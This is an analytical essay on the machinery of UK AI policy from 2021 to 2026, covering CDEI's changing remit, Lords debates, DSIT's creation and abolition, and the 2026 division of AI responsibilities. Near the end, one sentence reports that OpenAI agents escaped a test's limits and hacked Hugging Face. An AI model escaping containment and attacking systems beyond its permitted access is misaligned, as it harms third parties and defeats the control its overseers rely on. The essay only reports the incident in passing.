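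Other promises had slipped. The Defence AI Strategy was due within three months and took about nine. Ministers moved the white paper from early 2022 to the end of the year, and missed that date too. The action plan listed several smaller health projects but did not mention the national strategy for AI in health and social care, which ministers had expected to launch in early 2022. The Office for AI could not order the defence or health departments to hurry, which may explain some of these delays. But it was writing the white paper itself, and Clement-Jones thought the government was still arguing about whether to have general rules for AI or separate ones for each sector.

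The plan to measure success is the clearest example of a commitment that weakened. In September 2021 ministers said they would publish numerical indicators at regular intervals so that people could hold them to account. Ten months later they were still "developing" metrics and collecting basic data on the size of the AI industry. They said they would return to this in future versions of the action plan, which they would update every year. The UK government page for the plan lists no update after the day of publication. In July 2024, after a change of government, ministers announced a new *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (UK Parliament, 2024).

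"Churn" therefore fairly describes the frameworks around AI policy but not the programmes, since courses, fellowships and research centres continued as strategies changed. However, the means of checking progress did not carry over from one strategy to the next. Without a stable set of measures, neither Parliament nor the AI Council could tell whether joint ownership by two departments was slowing the work, so both critics and defenders of the arrangement had to argue from anecdotes.

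### CDEI's new job

The remit of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) changed more than that of any other AI body in these years, although its name and parent department stayed the same. By February 2021 ministers were reconsidering the functions they had given it in 2018. In July its first chair, Roger Taylor, and its first board finished their terms. Its *Two year review* (2021) described its past work and its plans.

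The centre had grown from 3 staff in 2018 to 46, and its budget had risen from £2.5 million in 2019/20 to £4.5 million in 2021/22. It had published 12 reports, including long reviews of online targeting and of bias in algorithms. According to the centre, the draft Online Safety Bill adopted the spirit of its recommendations on targeting. Taylor wrote that the debate had moved from choosing principles to applying them, and the centre was increasingly working as a partner to other public bodies. It had advised on the NHS contact-tracing app, and was helping Police Scotland with oversight of its technology and the Ministry of Defence with ethical principles for AI.

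CDEI chose three priorities for the following year: data sharing, responsible use of AI in the public sector, and "assurance", meaning independent checks on whether an AI system is safe and fair. The choice made sense because CDEI could now offer councils some of the practical help that Carly Kind had found they lacked. The new priorities also gave the centre a more distinct role. Under the National AI Strategy, CDEI would work on assurance, the Turing Institute would update the ethics guidance and the Office for AI would write the white paper. This came closer to the clear division of work that the Lords had wanted in 2018 than the bodies' founding documents had.

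The three priorities did not include looking for gaps in the rules, one of the centre's original jobs, although the Committee on Standards in Public Life had relied on CDEI to do it. An organisation that helps a police force design its safeguards is also in an awkward position if it later needs to criticise them. Statutory independence would have helped with this, but CDEI did not mention it in the review that marked Taylor's departure.

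### The debate of May 2022

The Lords debated *No Room for Complacency* on 25 May 2022, 17 months after its publication. Clement-Jones acknowledged that the government had produced a strategy, though it had not agreed to a Cabinet committee. According to Hansard, he said there was still a need for "a government mechanism for co-ordination and compliance at the highest level".

The newer complaint was about compliance. By 2022 the public sector had a framework for automated decisions, a transparency standard and guidelines on buying AI. Clement-Jones said that nobody made central or local government follow them, that there was no public register of AI systems, and that the Home Office appeared to be "still a law unto itself". He added that the Procurement Bill, which other peers were debating at that moment, contained nothing relevant to the guidelines. There were more documents to comply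 with than in 2020, but nobody yet had the job of checking compliance. A single minister for AI would not have solved this without the power to inspect other departments or withhold their money.

The Bishop of Oxford had sat on CDEI's board for its first three years. He thought that each field, from probation to social care, needed its own approach, and that government had "a key co-ordinating role". He agreed with Clement-Jones that there was no "robust co-ordinating body" yet. His comment is telling because CDEI was one of the bodies meant to bring order to the subject, but he did not say what powers the missing body should have or why the Office for AI could not fill the role.

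Others were less critical of the Office. Baroness Merron, for Labour, said there was no doubt that cross-departmental bodies like it could help, but asked how well the strategy had brought the government together so far. Lord Bilimoria, the president of the CBI, said people regularly asked him why digital policy sat in DCMS and not in BEIS. He wondered whether the joint unit might be a model for digital policy as a whole. He was one of the few people outside government to suggest extending the arrangement instead of ending it.

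Lord Parkinson, replying for the government, said the National AI Strategy had been well received, and he promised the action plan and the white paper. He said ministers were looking at "effective mechanisms" to coordinate regulators, but he did not respond to the request for a mechanism within government, to Bilimoria's question about the two departments or to Merron's about results. He praised several of CDEI's projects but did not address Clement-Jones's reminder that the Lords had urged a statutory footing for it. He said the Office for AI and CDEI were both "taking the lead" on explaining AI to the public. Clement-Jones thanked him for an elegant reply on a tricky cross-departmental subject and said peers always wanted "stronger meat".

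### Two wider Lords inquiries

Two other Lords committees reached similar conclusions in 2022, in inquiries on different subjects. In March the Justice and Home Affairs Committee published *Technology rules?*, on the use of AI and similar tools by the police and the courts. It counted more than 30 public bodies, programmes and initiatives with a role in governing these tools, and proposed a single independent national body established in law. The government declined to create one, arguing that there were already enough checks. The committee's count is good evidence of overlapping remits, but most of those bodies were specific to policing and justice, so merging the AI responsibilities of BEIS and DCMS would not have affected them.

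In August the Science and Technology Committee reported on the government's aim of making the UK a "science and technology superpower". It found many strategies with little follow-through and little to connect them, and often could not tell who was accountable for delivery. The committee was judging science policy as a whole, but its findings closely match the record on AI, including the missing measures. It also worried that ministers were adding new organisations to a crowded field. It gave as examples the National Science and Technology Council and the Office for Science and Technology Strategy, both of which the National AI Strategy had relied on for central leadership.

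## One department, then three, 2023 to 2026

The Lords had asked for a Cabinet committee on AI, but Rishi Sunak, who became prime minister in October 2022, reorganised the departments instead. The new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) opened on 7 February 2023 with functions from BEIS and DCMS, according to DSIT (2026). It took science, research and innovation from BEIS, and data, telecoms and online safety from DCMS. This brought together the parts of the two departments that had shared the Office for AI. DCMS kept culture, media and sport and dropped "Digital" from its name.

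One secretary of state could now settle questions that had previously required two to agree. But Sunak left GDS and the newer Central Digital and Data Office in the Cabinet Office, which was still responsible for the use of AI inside government. In late 2023 his government added a third team there, the Incubator for AI, whose engineers build tools for other departments. Responsibility for AI therefore remained divided between DSIT and the Cabinet Office until July 2024.

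### What became of the earlier bodies

DSIT absorbed the Office for AI into its AI policy directorate in early 2024. The Office had existed to coordinate AI policy between two departments, so it had little reason to remain a separate unit once a single department was responsible for that policy.

The government closed the AI Council in 2023. Ministers turned for outside expertise to a taskforce on the most advanced AI models, led by the investor Ian Hogarth. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, which tests such models for dangerous capabilities. Nobody took over the Council's task of holding ministers to account for the National AI Strategy.

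CDEI lost its advisory board in September 2023, and DSIT renamed the body the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in February 2024. It never received the statutory footing that ministers had intended in 2018. These changes removed most of the overlap between the Office for AI, the Council and CDEI, but they also removed two panels of outside advisers.

The Alan Turing Institute survived, but in 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, pressed it to concentrate on defence and national security, according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*. He wrote in a letter that its other work "would need to be reoriented" to support this. Because the institute relied on public money, Kyle evidently expected it to listen. Jean Innes, its chief executive, stepped down two months after the letter.

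### Did the merger help?

If joint ownership had been slowing AI policy, decisions should have come faster after February 2023, and it should have been clearer who was accountable for them. DSIT published the white paper on AI regulation on 29 March 2023, about a year after ministers had first promised it and seven weeks after the department opened. This was an encouraging early sign, but the Office for AI had been working on the paper long before the merger, so DSIT can take only some of the credit.

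By the autumn, two witnesses were telling peers that the approach still lacked direction. Dame Wendy Hall, who had co-led the 2017 review and sat on the AI Council, said she could not tell whether a functioning AI strategy existed. Jeremy Silver, chief executive of Digital Catapult, a publicly backed innovation centre, described the approach as somewhat fragmented. Both had worked closely with government, but these are only two opinions, and DSIT was less than a year old. Still, Hall's doubt is not a good sign, since she had helped propose the AI Council and ministers had published a strategy two years earlier.

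The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, provided firmer evidence in *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). Of the 87 government bodies that answered its survey, 37% were using AI, usually in only one or two ways, and 70% were testing or planning uses. Only 21% had an AI strategy. DSIT was responsible for AI policy overall, while the Cabinet Office led on AI adoption by public bodies and was drafting a strategy for it. The auditors wanted the two departments to settle who would be accountable for delivering the strategy. The Lords had asked much the same of BEIS and DCMS in 2018.

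Days after the July 2024 election, Keir Starmer's government announced a fuller merger, in which GDS, the Central Digital and Data Office and the Incubator for AI would combine and move to DSIT, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026). For the first time, one department was responsible for both national AI policy and AI inside government.

The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that follows up the auditors' work, reviewed progress in *Use of AI in Government* (March 2025). It found that about 28% of central government's computer systems were outdated in 2024, that around half the digital and data jobs advertised that year had gone unfilled, and that DSIT had no systematic way of collecting lessons from AI pilots and passing them on. The first two findings are weak evidence against the merger, because moving teams between departments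 does not replace old computers. The third is stronger evidence, because a central team is meant to share lessons between departments, although DSIT had had that job for only eight months when the report was published.

The committee also counted only 33 entries in the public register of government algorithms in January 2025. Lord Clement-Jones had complained in 2022 about compliance with the standard behind the register. Ministers had since made the standard compulsory for central departments, with little apparent effect.

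MPs found a similar problem in digital purchasing, where it was "not yet clear who is ultimately responsible" for making improvements after the 2024 changes, according to Civil Service World's *Government 'lacks capability' to address long-standing digital procurement issues*. DSIT's new centre of expertise would have 24 specialists, compared with about 6,000 commercial staff across government, mostly generalists.

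In March 2026 the DSIT minister Ian Murray told Parliament that the government had united its digital, data and AI teams in one centre, and he listed new products such as the GOV.UK app and a digital card for armed forces veterans (Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2026)). He did not claim that these products depended on the merger, and GDS had built many successful services from the Cabinet Office.

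In May 2026 Emran Mian, DSIT's most senior official, wrote a letter following up the Public Accounts Committee's report. He said that replacing contractors with permanent digital staff would require collective action across government, including through controls held by the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, according to Beyond The Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). DSIT could recommend that a department hire engineers, but could not exempt it from a headcount limit.

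In June 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, the MPs who scrutinised DSIT, published the most critical assessment. Emily Middleton, a senior DSIT official, had told the MPs that there was "serious fragmentation" in the public sector's digital spending, which exceeded £26 billion a year. The committee found no clear plan for achieving the government's digital vision and no overarching measures of progress. Ministers had also failed to produce measures for the National AI Strategy, and the problem persisted after the merger.

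The MPs also blamed the 2024 reorganisation. They wrote that the delays it caused, combined with shifting priorities, had "hamstrung" the digital plans the government published in January 2025. They thought the Cabinet Office should have housed the digital centre all along, but considered it unrealistic to reverse the move so late in the parliament (Trendall, 2026, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*).

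Heloise Dunlop took a kinder view in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, an article for the Institute for Government. She accepted that DSIT had at first struggled to influence the rest of government and that taking on digital government had caused "teething problems". But she thought the department made sense, because it brought related subjects together and could consider AI alongside other technologies and the infrastructure they need. She thought it was just starting to work well. Her view is compatible with the MPs', since a sensible merger can still delay progress by a year or two. DSIT had little more time than that after the 2024 transfer, and during 2025 ministers announced four more changes to its responsibilities, including ones affecting cyber security and space weather.

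### The division of July 2026

On 14 July 2026 DSIT published a long account of who in the department was accountable for what. Within about a week Andy Burnham had become prime minister and abolished it. The UK government set out the new arrangement on 22 July in a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026):

- The Cabinet Office took AI strategy, the adoption of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute. A new AI Taskforce, supported by a prime ministerial adviser, would drive the overall strategy from a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.
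- The business department took science and innovation, and became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST).
- DCMS took GDS, telecoms and online safety, and regained the word "Digital".

Burnham also gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, the right to attend Cabinet. Narayan works across the centre of government and BIST, according to City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’*.

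| Function | Before February 2023 | February 2023 to July 2024 | July 2024 to July 2026 | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI strategy | BEIS and DCMS | DSIT | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| AI adoption inside government | Cabinet Office | Cabinet Office | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| GDS | Cabinet Office | Cabinet Office | DSIT | DCMS |
| Science and innovation | BEIS | DSIT | DSIT | BIST |
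| Telecoms and online safety | DCMS | DSIT | DSIT | DCMS |
| AI Security Institute | Did not exist | DSIT, from November 2023 | DSIT | Cabinet Office |

Much of this restores the position before 2023. The largest difference is that the Cabinet Office now leads on national AI strategy. A taskforce working for the prime minister should get other departments' attention more easily than the Office for AI did, at least while the prime minister is interested.

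The move of GDS to DCMS is also new. GDS had spent most of its life in the Cabinet Office, where the MPs had wanted it, although City AM described the move as a return to DCMS. The change separated the people who lead on AI adoption from many of those who do the technical work. The Incubator for AI is now part of GDS, as Dunlop pointed out, and a DCMS management chart from September 2026 also lists the Government Chief AI Officer under GDS. For example, if the Cabinet Office wants every department to use an AI tool for sorting correspondence, the engineers best placed to build it work for the culture secretary.

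AI policy outside government is also split between departments. The Cabinet Office has overall strategy, while BIST keeps AI policy on growth, innovation and infrastructure, according to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026). Ministers told the Lords that BIST also gained the Sovereign AI Unit. A decision about a large data centre could easily involve both departments, since it concerns infrastructure and would probably feature in any national strategy. Narayan's joint post may help because he can take part in discussions in both departments, but he has no formal position in DCMS, where GDS sits.

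### The government's case

Baroness Anderson, a Cabinet Office minister, defended the changes in July, in answer to an urgent question from peers. "We should not see science and technology as an isolated issue," she said, according to City AM. She argued that the changes would make government more coherent and agile. In the fact sheet, ministers described technology and innovation as the foundation of every future industry and public service, so they wanted to place both in the departments where they could have the most direct effect. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said that combining research with business and trade would help turn British inventions into products.

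This resembles Caroline Dinenage's case in 2020 for sharing out AI policy, but Burnham's government drew a different conclusion about ministers. Anderson presented a dedicated AI minister attending Cabinet as a benefit of the new structure, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. The government can spread AI policy across departments and still have one minister speak for it, provided that he has enough authority over the departments doing the work.

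Some outsiders saw advantages in parts of the plan. *Burnham’s Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*, from the defence and security think tank RUSI, welcomed DCMS's wider role against disinformation because it brought coherence to a scattered subject. *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, from BCS, the professional body for computing, listed possible gains such as closer links between research and industrial strategy, but warned against letting science become "a junior partner" and against disrupting AI governance. Markson's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026) quotes Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, as saying that embedding these subjects across government "has merit".

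### Objections and costs

Onwurah was more worried about the practicalities, fearing that splitting DSIT three ways would fragment policy and overload departments that might lack the capacity. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, told the Lords that any such reorganisation would take 12 months, and that "12 months is an eternity in AI". He wanted assurances that the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit would not lose momentum. His estimate may have been too low, given what the MPs had found about GDS almost two years after its previous move.

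Ben Johnson, a former DSIT adviser, told City AM that science and AI would have to compete with workers' rights, steel and industrial strategy for attention in the business department. Dom Hallas of the Startup Coalition, which lobbies for young technology companies, called the abolition "clearly a bad thing", although he thought Narayan was the best person to make up for it. Hallas also noticed that AI policy was moving closer to the centre of government even as the work spread across three departments.

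Dunlop doubted that moving AI to the centre would do much for its use in public services, because GDS had struggled to transform government from the Cabinet Office. GDS's record is a reason to doubt that proximity to the prime minister solves coordination, but not a decisive one, because GDS did not have the same backing from a taskforce and a minister attending Cabinet. Her stronger point was that all three departments have wider responsibilities than DSIT had, so none will give technology the same attention. She argued that if Burnham thought DSIT was weak, he should have backed it.

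Reorganising also costs money. In *Creating and dismantling government departments* (2019), Tim Durrant and Gemma Tetlow of the Institute for Government put the cost of setting up a new department at about £15 million in the first year, plus up to £34 million in lost productivity while staff adjusted. Dunlop wrote that a reorganisation can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once it includes new computer systems and bringing civil servants' salaries into line. None of these figures is an estimate for DSIT. Burnham renamed and enlarged existing departments, which should be cheaper than creating a new one, but thousands of staff still had to move. The institute had warned in 2010 that such changes were "usually poorly managed" and "always costly", according to Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s demise need not be a disaster*.

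### The handover, August and September 2026

Events in the first weeks partly supported the critics. A fortnight after the announcement, the government had still not confirmed ministers' portfolios or where DSIT's civil servants would go, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026). The press had published a list of where teams would move, but ministers would not say whether it was accurate. Onwurah wrote to all three secretaries of state asking them to confirm the details by 21 August.

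Their joint reply is dated 8 September, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026). More than seven weeks after the abolition, ministers had still not settled where to place a small number of policy areas and corporate functions, MLex reported. They expected to do so by the end of the month. This was untidy but fairly minor, and the reply at least made clear how the Cabinet Office and BIST were dividing AI policy.

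In July, agents built by the American company OpenAI escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 4 September Onwurah sent Narayan a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), addressed to him at both of his departments. She asked what the incident meant for Britain's AI safety framework, whether the reporting rules were adequate and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough. Under the joint BEIS and DCMS arrangement she would have had no single AI minister to ask, so in this respect the new structure is clearer, even though the minister works in two departments.

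Parliament's oversight became more divided. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) reported that a business committee would scrutinise BIST, while Onwurah's committee, renamed the Science and Technology Committee, would formally cover only the Government Office for Science. On 15 September, Onwurah's committee nevertheless held a hearing on DSIT's abolition. The six witnesses included Hallas and Alex Thomas, executive director of the Institute for Government.

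Burnham also cut the number of Cabinet committees and sub-committees from 12 to seven that month. One of those he abolished covered digital government and technology, along with science, research and innovation. It had replaced a science and technology committee in autumn 2025, and was probably the closest match to what the Lords had proposed in 2020. Research Agenda reported that no Cabinet committee now has a specific brief for science or technology. If the Cabinet Office, BIST and DCMS disagree about AI, they will have to settle it between themselves, get it onto the agenda of a committee with another purpose, or take it to the prime minister.
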